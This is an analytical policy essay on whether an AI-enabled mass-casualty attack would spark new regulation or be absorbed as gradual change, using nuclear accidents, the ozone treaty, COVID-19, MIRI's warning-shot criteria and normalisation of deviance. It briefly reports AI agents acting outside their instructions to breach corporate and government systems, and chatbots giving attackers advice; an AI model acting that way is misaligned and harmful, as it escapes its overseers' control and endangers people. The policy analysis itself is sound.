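# How Societies Perceive AI-Enabled Catastrophes: Decisive Events or Gradual Change

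## What counts as a catastrophe and what counts as a step

A government or a public might treat a large attack carried out with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) as a break with the past that demands new rules, or as one more step in the development of a technology that has been growing stronger for years. Much planning in AI policy depends on which view they would take, because many who want binding rules doubt they can get them in ordinary times. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Whether a crisis would have that effect depends on how people interpret it.

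Suppose three people with no scientific training release poison gas in a large city's main railway station, and sixty people die. The police find a laptop containing four months of exchanges with a chatbot that the group had downloaded and run on its own machine.

In one account of that morning, the group used a chatbot in place of the trained chemist that making such a weapon once required. According to this account, laws that monitor chemicals and chemists no longer cover the danger, because anyone with a laptop can now attempt what only a few experts could do before. The event becomes known by its date, and legislators return early from their holidays.

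The same attack can also be described as a step. Besides a chatbot, the attackers used a video site, a hardware shop and a rented van, and terrorists had used poison gas before. Chatbots had already appeared in the case files of a bombing in Delhi, a car explosion in Las Vegas and a stabbing in Finland. In this account, the attack is much like those cases but with more casualties.

The list in the second account is real. In November 2026 the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, reviewed more than thirty cases in which attackers had used AI and more than seventy people had died in total, the news aggregator HeadTopics reported in *Southport Inquiry*. Both accounts of the station attack are factually correct, but the first compares it with a world in which such people could not make such a weapon, and the second compares it with the previous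 attack on the list.

Specialists offer support for seeing an AI-enabled attack either as a decisive event or as a step in a gradual change. A 2026 commentary in Breaking Defense warns AI companies that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could bring on the unpredictable, heavy-handed regulation they are trying to avoid. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That forecast is about terrorists, not their audience, but an official who shared it would have a reason to describe an attack as a step in a gradual change.

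### Terms

A catastrophic misuse event is an attack or crime in which people use AI to cause mass casualties or very large damage. The station attack would be one. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) examines how the first might happen. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper gave the team's cut-off as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These figures also appear in certain AI laws. The word "misuse" excludes accidents and cases where AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) act outside their instructions, since nobody intended the harm.

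A capability gain is an increase in what AI systems can do, usually spread over many model releases. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told a conference panel that defenders had long relied on attacks being slow, costly and dependent on expertise, and that newer models are changing all of this. Nobody can put a date on that change, but some gains can be dated. Governments took notice of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in spring 2026 because that one model could find thousands of weaknesses in the software underlying the internet. The distinction between an event and a capability gain is therefore not perfectly clean.

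A focusing event, in political science, is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that can push an issue onto the agenda. Chatham House gives the example of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, after which states agreed to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. A policy window is a short period in which major policy change becomes politically possible. The financial crisis of 2007–08 opened one, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III rules on bank capital. Windows close when attention moves on, groups that opposed change regain influence, or another crisis takes priority.

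In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event short of the worst case that makes a larger future danger believable. Writers disagree about how much harm the phrase implies:

- The entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a still worse one by raising concern. It has a separate phrase, "warning sign", for anything that raises concern, whatever its size.
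- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build AI of human-level generality, has in mind a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment".
- The essay *Warning shots* (2026) sets the bar far lower and includes the Hugging Face incident, which takes its name from the largest platform for sharing open AI models.

Even a demonstration can qualify under the broad definition. On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. Juelich (2026) cites this finding in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The test harmed nobody, so it could serve as a warning without being a focusing event.

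Normalisation is the process by which people come to treat something once alarming as ordinary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, calls this "frog boiling" in its analysis *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026). Its examples are police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response, and robot assaults in Ukraine, which the press now covers as defence industry news.

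Attribution is the public or official judgement that AI materially contributed to an event. The Delhi bombing of November 2025 shows how hard that judgement can be to make. According to CSIS, the charge sheet filed by India's National Investigation Agency reportedly states that the principal accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build an explosive device. A reader could see this as an AI-enabled bombing or as a conventional bombing prepared with online research. Even a wrong attribution can shape the political response, because that response depends on what people believe about the cause.

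### Four questions about one event

The claim that a disaster would "wake people up" usually combines four claims: people would notice it, they would blame AI, policy would change, and the change would fit the danger. An event can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* divides the question further, into eight tests, several of which (whether the event is vivid, sudden and surprising) concern only whether people notice it.

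Public attention to a cyberattack does not match its technical seriousness. In 2015 attackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian energy companies and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but the attack left little impression outside the security profession. The 2021 ransom attack on Colonial Pipeline caused no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, but it stopped fuel deliveries across the south-eastern United States. People queued for petrol and panic-bought it, and the White House stepped in. MIRI concludes that disruption to daily life affects public attention more than technical sophistication does. That seems right but incomplete, because Americans were always more likely to remember an attack in their own country.

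Everybody may notice an event without connecting it to AI. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of AI's involvement. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and when MIRI wrote about it in August, nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. People can also blame a company's decision rather than the technology. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account for misuse eight months earlier but had not told the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), Canadian authorities were angered by OpenAI's decision not to report it.

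Policy change is another criterion. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Yet Chatham House judges that the Pandemic Agreement that followed leaves critical guidance either missing or non-binding. Whether policy changed can also depend on whose policy is meant. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its handling of cyber emergencies afterwards, but the attack led to very little change at the international level, where no institution had jurisdiction.

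People most often skip the last question, whether the change fits the danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon, after which AI companies argue that they must rush to build a better AI for pandemic defence. People would notice the event, assign blame and change policy, but AI development would speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses game theory to reach a similar result, that a warning shot leaves the race as it was unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for the damage. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that more attention may not produce solutions if the problems are hard. The change can also be too restrictive. The commentary in Breaking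 Defense warns of rules so clumsy that they would hold back American AI to China's benefit.

Whether a response fits depends on which danger one has in mind, and writers on AI risk misunderstand each other because they have different dangers in mind. MIRI considers an AI-caused pandemic a weaker warning shot partly because governments would probably respond with pandemic preparedness instead of hostility to AI. That response would be a failure to someone who fears superintelligence (AI more capable than all humans), but close to ideal to someone who fears the next pandemic.

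The four also don't always come in order. Governments can tighten biosecurity after an outbreak without deciding that AI was to blame. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the discussion that Bracy reports, remarked that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation, and that timing, public pressure and the way shocks combine also matter.

### AI-enabled harm as of December 2026

AI-assisted hacking is common. In 2025, Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent did most of the work on its own. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take large amounts of private data. In 2026, agents acting outside their instructions, rather than being misused, breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia.

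So far, people planning physical attacks have used AI for advice. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague has counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI (*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, 2026). Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks. In May 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* had found limited evidence that AI significantly improves what terrorists can do, and described many of the feared uses as hypothetical. The Boko Haram interviews weaken that assessment for conventional weapons but not for biological ones.

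AI has not been the main cause of any known mass-casualty attack. Casper said in October that there had been no major biological or chemical incident. Juelich wrote on 2 December that the known cases had not reached the catastrophic threshold, and no attack reported by 5 December had changed that. Casper still sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

The words "main cause" matter because people did die in attacks included in the Southport list. Brian Fishman of OpenAI told the inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. He has an interest in saying so, but as more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one, whether or not it helped them much. The seventy-odd deaths on the list exceed the fifty that Casper and colleagues require for a single catastrophe, but they were spread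 over thirty cases and several countries and have not been counted as one.

### Three views

Some people expect the public to see a catastrophic misuse of AI as a decisive event. The shock would draw attention to AI, the public would blame it, and governments would adopt rules that had been politically impossible shortly before.

Others expect that people used to a series of smaller AI-assisted crimes would see the attack as one more, blame the attackers, and keep using and building the technology much as before.

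A third group doubts that the worst harm will come as a single event. It expects many smaller losses to add up, such as the gradual erosion of oversight and resilience that Bracy describes in organisations dependent on AI. On this view, there would be no single day when people had to decide what had happened.

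## The view that a catastrophe would register as a break and open the way to new rules

People who expect a catastrophe to bring new rules start by pointing out that ordinary politics has produced few. In March 2026 Chatham House described the obstacles. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Many other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrain it. Companies also outspend regulators. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act.

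On this view, better summits would not fix the problem, because each party is following its own interests. A disaster might, because governments that had seen only the drawbacks of a treaty would have to weigh them against a second disaster. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a crisis also shortens the time available for decisions and weakens those who could normally block them. Chatham House does not want a crisis and calls its own approach "second-best", but it thinks a crisis is plausible enough to plan for. Its examples include small groups engineering pathogens with AI, AI failures freezing financial markets, and autonomous weapons starting a conflict.

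The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) recount in *During Disaster*. The attacks of September 11 changed aviation security worldwide. In both cases, the new rules outlasted the alarm that produced them. People who hold this view value policy windows mainly because the institutions that governments create while a window is open can last for decades.

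### How a shock moves a government

The political scientist John Kingdon supplied the standard account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He pictured policymaking as three streams that flow more or less independently, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*:

- The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention.
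- The policy stream contains the ideas and proposals that people inside and outside government have developed.
- The politics stream contains the balance of parties, the demands of interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

Major change becomes possible when someone brings the three streams together. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, energy and money persuading others that a solution they already favour solves a problem that has just gained attention.

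A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream. Statistics can worsen for years without prompting anyone to act, and Kingdon thought that problems usually need "a little push". An attack can provide that push, but not a draft law. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that solutions may have to exist before a problem gets attention, since attention often shifts to another problem before officials can work out options from scratch. They add that most policy windows close before anyone uses them.

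The result of the railway station attack would therefore depend heavily on which bills legislators already had. If the only finished draft restricted the sale of chemicals, they would probably pass that one, even if every newspaper in the country was writing about chatbots.

Kingdon applied the term "focusing event" to disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experiences. Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. He had already developed a narrower definition in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and in a 1998 article. It has four parts: the event is sudden and rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls or could fall on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at the same time.

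Suddenness matters partly because officials can say that nobody could have foreseen the event, which shifts blame from people to chance. It also matters that the public and officials learn of the event at the same time, presumably because officials then have no time to decide privately what it means. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will attract.

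The station attack would pass all four tests as an act of terrorism, though less clearly as an AI event. The public would learn of the deaths that morning, but the police would know about the laptop some time before anyone else, and the government could choose when and how to reveal it.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a puzzle that Kingdon's theory also leaves, which is why most areas of policy stay the same for long periods when so many things can push an issue onto the agenda. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an explanation in 1993, called punctuated equilibrium, which they restate in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006). A legislature or a president can deal with only a few issues at once, so governments leave the rest to communities of specialists. When a single interest dominates one of these communities,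 it has what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, which rests on an institution in charge of the issue and a simple, attractive image that justifies leaving it in charge. Small complaints lead to small adjustments, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

A policy monopoly breaks down when the public image of an issue changes. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while the public associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, and began to lose it when opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage. Outsiders who had stayed away then felt entitled to intervene, and each newcomer attracted others. Federal crime policy went through the same process in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings rose together, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in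 real terms between 1969 and 1972. Attention later shifted elsewhere, but institutions created in this way tend to last.

For AI, the image that protects existing policy would be a race for growth and national advantage. A catastrophic attack could replace it with an image of sixty people dead in a train station. Police chiefs, health ministers and defence committees that had left AI to technology ministries would then demand a say in how it is governed.

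However, the theory only partly supports this view. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, where grains added one at a time may eventually cause a large slide. A burst of new policy can follow one large shock or minor events that add up. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience of the same problem rather than after a single event. A government that acted the week after an attack might already have been close to acting.

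### Two reactors and a hole in the sky

Two nuclear accidents make a useful comparison because the less harmful one came first. On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. American regulators overhauled operator training and emergency planning, and the industry created an institute that inspected plants and showed managers how their plants compared with others. Foreign governments studied the accident, some closely, but did not press for a treaty. The accident had harmed nobody abroad and had exposed failures that the United States could correct by itself.

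When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet, and workers at a Swedish power station discovered the fallout two days later. No international rule obliged a state to warn its neighbours, and no country could create one alone. Within five months governments had agreed two binding conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff knew how to draft treaties. Nuclear operators around the world also founded an association modelled on the American institute, so the Three Mile Island accident, seven years before Chernobyl, contributed to the international response.

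Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer without a disaster of that kind. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases, were destroying the layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers held off regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which the world has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. By the time of the discovery, the UN Environment Programme had built a forum for negotiation. The chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit, and it switched to supporting regulation. Even the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, came to support a strong treaty.

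Together, the three cases suggest five conditions for an international agreement: a trusted institution, a cause that nobody can seriously dispute, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a remedy that is ready to use.

For AI companies, Three Mile Island is probably the most alarming of the three. The accident killed nobody, but the United States approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. It was not the only cause, since American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before then. The *Hindenburg* is the more extreme comparison. The airship burned in front of newsreel cameras in 1937, and passenger airships never recovered. A "Hindenburg moment" or "Chernobyl moment" for AI, in this sense, would be an accident or attack after which the public distrusted the whole technology, including parts unrelated to the harm. The Breaking Defense commentary expresses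 a milder form of this fear, warning companies of clumsy regulation after a terrorist attack. Reformers and worried investors can make the same forecast while hoping for opposite things. Their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right, because the prospect of a backlash is useful to anyone who wants companies to accept modest rules now.

### Chatham House's three crises

Chatham House chose three other precedents. Its example of success is the financial crisis of 2007–08. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and banks failed in all the major economies at once, so no large government could treat the crisis as another country's problem. Regulators understood how panic spreads from bank to bank. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed and could use emergency powers. Besides the banking laws, the crisis led to the Financial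 Stability Board, an international monitoring body, and a system that scores the world's most important banks and automatically imposes closer supervision and higher capital requirements on those that score above set levels. Poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence over the new rules, so Chatham House warns governments to prepare or have rules imposed on them.

WannaCry offers mixed support for this view. The ransomware exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, in an update that many organisations had not installed, and an independent researcher stopped its spread the same evening by buying a web domain. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre gained authority because its staff had expertise that others suddenly needed. Chatham House also credits the attack with helping states to clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits.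 But the attack at most strengthened an existing rule, because a UN expert group had developed the relevant norms in 2015, two years before WannaCry, and later talks reaffirmed them and worked out how to apply them.

COVID-19 is a warning that a catastrophe may not open the way to new rules. Scientists and governments disputed the origin of the virus, expertise became a partisan matter, and states blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) had no enforcement powers.

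Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules if the problem is clear and undeniable, harms all the major powers equally, and falls in a field where people already accept technical experts' authority, and if coordinating bodies already exist. These conditions overlap heavily with the five drawn from the reactor accidents and the ozone hole, so all six cases can go in one table.

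| Event | Harm across borders | Cause agreed | Institution in place | Politics | Remedy ready | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | US regulator; IAEA with voluntary standards | Little foreign demand for a treaty | Yes, within the US | US safety reforms, voluntary international reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member | Foreign pressure and a more open Soviet policy | Yes: IAEA staff could draft treaties | Two binding conventions in five months |
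| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes, after a decade of dispute | UN Environment Programme | US government and DuPont in favour | Yes: substitutes for CFCs | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes, in all major economies | Yes | Central banks, finance ministries, G20 | Shared interest in rescue | Yes: emergency powers | Basel III, Financial Stability Board, Dodd-Frank |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes, unevenly | Flaw known; culprit named later | New British centre; none internationally | Expert-led and informal | Yes: a software update | British reforms, little international change |
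| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | No | WHO, without enforcement powers | Blame and competition for vaccines | Vaccines, but no enforceable rules | Pandemic Agreement with weak obligations |

A terrorist attack using AI would meet few of Chatham House's own conditions. It would probably strike one country, and experts would argue over how much the chatbot had contributed. If the attackers had used a downloaded Chinese model to kill Americans, or an American model to kill Chinese people, each government could blame someone else. No international body has real authority over AI. On most of these points, the attack would look more like COVID-19 than like the financial crisis. An AI failure that froze every major banking system at once would meet the conditions much better. The precedents therefore give more reason to expect binding global rules after a vast accident than after deliberate misuse.

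National rules are easier to get. Three Mile Island, the Exxon Valdez and WannaCry all changed national policy, although none met every condition for an international agreement.

### Famous cases, and one famous failure

All six events are famous, and some are famous because rules followed. People looking for a precedent for AI remember Chernobyl. They are less likely to bring up the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents and led only to a non-binding action plan. Nor did every treaty need a catastrophe. States agreed to demilitarise Antarctica, and to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, before any disaster in either place. Chatham House picked its three crises to show a range of impacts and responses, which is a sensible way to find out how crises can unfold but cannot show how often they lead to anything. For that, one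 would need a list of shocks that somebody had compiled without looking at what came next. (The record of weapons treaties after mass-casualty attacks is a closer test, and a later section takes it up.)

Birkland's research comes closer to that standard because it covers whole classes of disaster, but its findings are less encouraging. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters bring more press coverage and official attention but do not set off the mobilisation that changes an agenda. Even an event that dominates the agenda may not change policy. School shootings in the United States, for example, seldom do, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

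The conditions have a similar weakness, because analysts derived them from the same few events they are now used to explain. Six events are too few to show which of five conditions mattered. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* also gives three different lists. It opens its case studies with four factors (framing, authority, existing pathways and incentives), explains the financial crisis by a somewhat different four, and names five in its conclusion, where it adds technical innovations. The lists overlap considerably and may well be broadly right, but they would be more convincing if someone had used them to predict the outcome of a crisis before it happened.

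COVID-19 is the hardest case for this view. It was enormous and affected everybody, yet it produced few lasting international institutions or rules. One possible defence is that it was never a focusing event in Birkland's sense. DeLeo and colleagues found that it fully met only one of his four criteria, harm. It was rare but not sudden, it had no particular location, and American health officials knew of the virus before the public did.

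The pandemic still drew attention. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of several diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times from 1995 to 2020, and COVID-19 had a far larger effect on both than SARS, Ebola, bird flu or swine flu. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. Those laws paid for tests, sick leave, loans and benefits, but none of them reformed institutions to prevent another pandemic. The study ends in 2020, during the crisis, and DeLeo and colleagues expected deeper reform later. They also suggest that long crises create several chances for reform instead of one. In December 2021, governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which took more than three years to finish and which the United States did not join.

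Birkland's definition justifies excluding COVID-19 from the theory, but it would probably also exclude an engineered pandemic, one of the forms of AI misuse that specialists fear most. As with COVID-19, cases would probably mount over weeks, officials would see the early signs first, and governments would argue about where the pathogen had come from. A gas attack on one station would fit the definition far better, so the theory may work best for smaller catastrophes.

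### Whether preparation decides

A better answer to COVID-19 from people who hold this view is that preparation determines what a crisis produces. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, which phases down gases called hydrofluorocarbons. A full American-led draft had existed for years before the politics allowed governments to adopt it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* recommends similarly drafting AI agreements before a crisis, with a fixed core and parts that negotiators can swap to suit the events. It also recommends that governments agree in advance which events would activate emergency powers, give their AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) a formal role in emergencies, and set up joint investigations so that allied countries can announce the cause of the crisis together.

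The governments that cannot agree now would have to write the draft. Chatham House argues that they can settle technical language and basic obligations in calm conditions, when signing commits nobody, and leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty for later. That might work for a hotline or a duty to report incidents. It seems much less likely to work for restrictions on the most advanced models, because governments are deadlocked over enforcement. If the draft postponed the question of inspections, China's main objection would still be unanswered when the crisis came, and governments in a hurry might adopt the draft without any inspections.

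Preparation can also be used to explain any outcome, since people can credit it when rules follow a disaster and blame a lack of it when they do not. Chatham House attributes part of the failure over COVID-19 to the WHO's lack of enforcement powers. Yet at the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the IAEA's safety standards were voluntary, and its inspectors visited power stations only when the host country invited them. The WHO had also prepared before COVID-19, as its members had strengthened the international rules on reporting disease after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The larger differences between 1986 and 2020 seem to be that the source of the fallout was undisputed and the Soviet government was becoming more open, and drafting rules in advance could not have produced either.

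The claim can be tested if someone judges readiness before the event. Chatham House did so in March 2026, writing that no international institution had made substantial progress on AI or yet looked well suited to managing a global AI crisis. If the station attack had happened that month, people who hold this view should, by their own reasoning, have expected a rush of national laws, drawn mostly from existing bills, and no binding global agreement.

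## The view that a catastrophe would be absorbed as one more step

Sceptics doubt that even the national laws would follow. The station attack could become one more entry on the list of AI-assisted crimes even if people cared about the victims. They argue that a disaster must meet several conditions before it changes how governments treat AI, and that the most likely disasters fail to meet at least one.

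### Eight tests

MIRI has worked out this argument in the most detail. In August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *Warning shots for AI existential risk* on its blog, with eight criteria that an event must meet to bring about an effective response:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- Timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
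- Visceral: it makes an impression, and people notice it.
- Sudden: the harm arrives over a short period, so that people experience a single moment instead of getting used to a new normal.
- Unexpected: it surprises the people whose minds it would have to change.
- Attribution: people believe that AI caused it or made a real difference, whether or not they are right.
- Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, not enthusiastic about it.
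- Response availability: well-placed advocates have a finished policy to offer.

MIRI grades several kinds of event as pass, uncertain or fail on each criterion except the last, which depends more on the state of politics than on the event.

If an event had an 80% chance of passing each of the seven graded tests, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 20% chance of passing all seven. The real chance would be higher because the tests overlap. A sudden event, for example, is usually also visceral. Still, anyone who pictures a vivid disaster and concludes that it would alert the world to the danger has probably checked only two or three of the tests.

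An AI-assisted pandemic is a plausible candidate for a decisive event. AI systems have already shown that they can enable more people to do dangerous work on pathogens, and nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that anyone may download. A severe outbreak would certainly get people's attention, but governments might not act in time. A bad enough pandemic could overwhelm them while barely slowing the AI companies, and the chance to regulate those companies might pass during the emergency.

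MIRI sees attribution as the first major problem, since scientists have not settled even where the 1918 influenza began. The other problem is that a backlash against AI might not follow. AI companies have long promised medical benefits, and doctors would probably be using AI to fight the outbreak, so governments would have an excellent reason to adopt more of it. Governments might not even make ordinary preparations for the next pandemic. After COVID-19, they could have stockpiled protective equipment, monitored wastewater for new pathogens and cleaned the air in public buildings, but MIRI judges that they have done surprisingly little.

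The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes a more pointed example from the same pandemic, the response to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Before 2020, some biosecurity experts feared that a laboratory leak could start a pandemic, and they worried especially about this research. It is uncertain whether COVID-19 began with a leak, but the possibility alone could have persuaded governments to ban the riskiest experiments. The companion reports that the research was instead continuing largely unhindered around the world in August 2025.

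That is a little too bleak. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Bioinfohazards*, funders have broadly withdrawn from such research since the pandemic, though it remains legal. In *Caring, the problem within*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson credits an executive order by President Trump. He counts 13 years of effort before the order, and Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not copied it. If the pandemic caused that change, it did so slowly and incompletely.

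A cyberattack on critical infrastructure would be easier to attribute to AI but less surprising. Water, power, food, transport and banking have far too many targets to defend at once. MIRI thinks political or strategic attackers are more likely than ransom seekers, because defenders may get early access to the best models and fix weaknesses first, and a ransom attack on this scale would attract the authorities. Such an attack would pass the visceral test fairly easily because it interrupts a service people need. MIRI is also almost certain that the next attackers will use AI. In the Mexican government breaches, the speed at which code changed was a clear sign that the attackers had used it.

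Cyberattacks may become more frequent and more severe without a moment that everyone remembers. They have happened before, films have depicted them and experts have warned of them for years. An attack would surprise people only if it did exceptional damage or revealed that AI could do something nobody had thought possible.

Backlash is also doubtful, because the AI companies already have a reply. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 hacking operation, it asked why it should keep releasing such models and answered that the same abilities made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". If a hostile state were responsible, the attack would probably come during a wider crisis and the public would direct its anger at that state. But MIRI accepts that if the disruption continued for long enough, people would start to suspect that AI-aided defence could not keep up with AI-aided attack.

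MIRI concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an appropriate response. This conclusion supports MIRI's own position, since it wants a halt now and is arguing with people who would rather wait. MIRI has not applied its tests to past disasters with known outcomes, such as Chernobyl, so nobody knows how well the tests distinguish events that changed policy from events that did not.

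### What NASA got used to

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of its booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). It was 36°F (2°C) that morning, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them.

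The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, but she found in the archives that managers had followed them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called what had happened an "incremental descent into poor judgment". Her term for the process, the normalisation of deviance, is now used well beyond spaceflight.

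For years, shuttles had returned with damaged seals. Each time, engineers noted the damage as a possible danger, studied it and tried a remedy, such as a heat-resistant putty. NASA then formally accepted the risk and flew again. When the shuttle returned safely, engineers included the damage it had survived in the standard they used to judge the next flight. NASA therefore came to accept flying with eroding seals gradually, rather than through a single decision.

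The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. In *System Effects*, Vaughan divides them into three kinds. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The rest had become routine, and engineers took a familiar pattern of damage as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

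On this view, AI-assisted crime is easy to absorb for three reasons. Months can pass between alarming cases of the same kind. A bombing in one country looks like a product of local politics. Few detectives are now surprised to find a chatbot in a suspect's search history, though this once made headlines.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They look for four conditions that preceded *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019:

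- Production pressure, under which people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger.
- False assurance from past success.
- Structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps warnings from reaching anyone who could act on them.
- Overseers who lose their independence from the organisations they oversee.

They find all four at the leading AI companies, where each release that passes without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. They admit that companies learning as they go could produce the same evidence. To tell the two apart, they propose that future work examine when companies rewrite their safety policies. Changes that follow new safety findings would point to learning, while changes that follow a competitor's moves would point to normalisation.

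Vaughan's theory supports sceptics less than they sometimes suppose. It explains how organisations come to accept small warnings before a disaster, so it fits the thirty-odd cases before the Southport Inquiry fairly well. It does not predict indifference to the disaster itself, and NASA was not indifferent to the loss of Challenger. A presidential commission investigated, the managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other posts or retired early, engineers joined every stage of the pre-launch review, and NASA created a new safety office at its headquarters.

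Later events are better evidence for the sceptics. NASA never gave the new office the direct authority the commission had called for, and local safety staff still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. The budget rose and then fell. A new administrator adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", NASA cut safety staff again, and a run of successful flights revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle.

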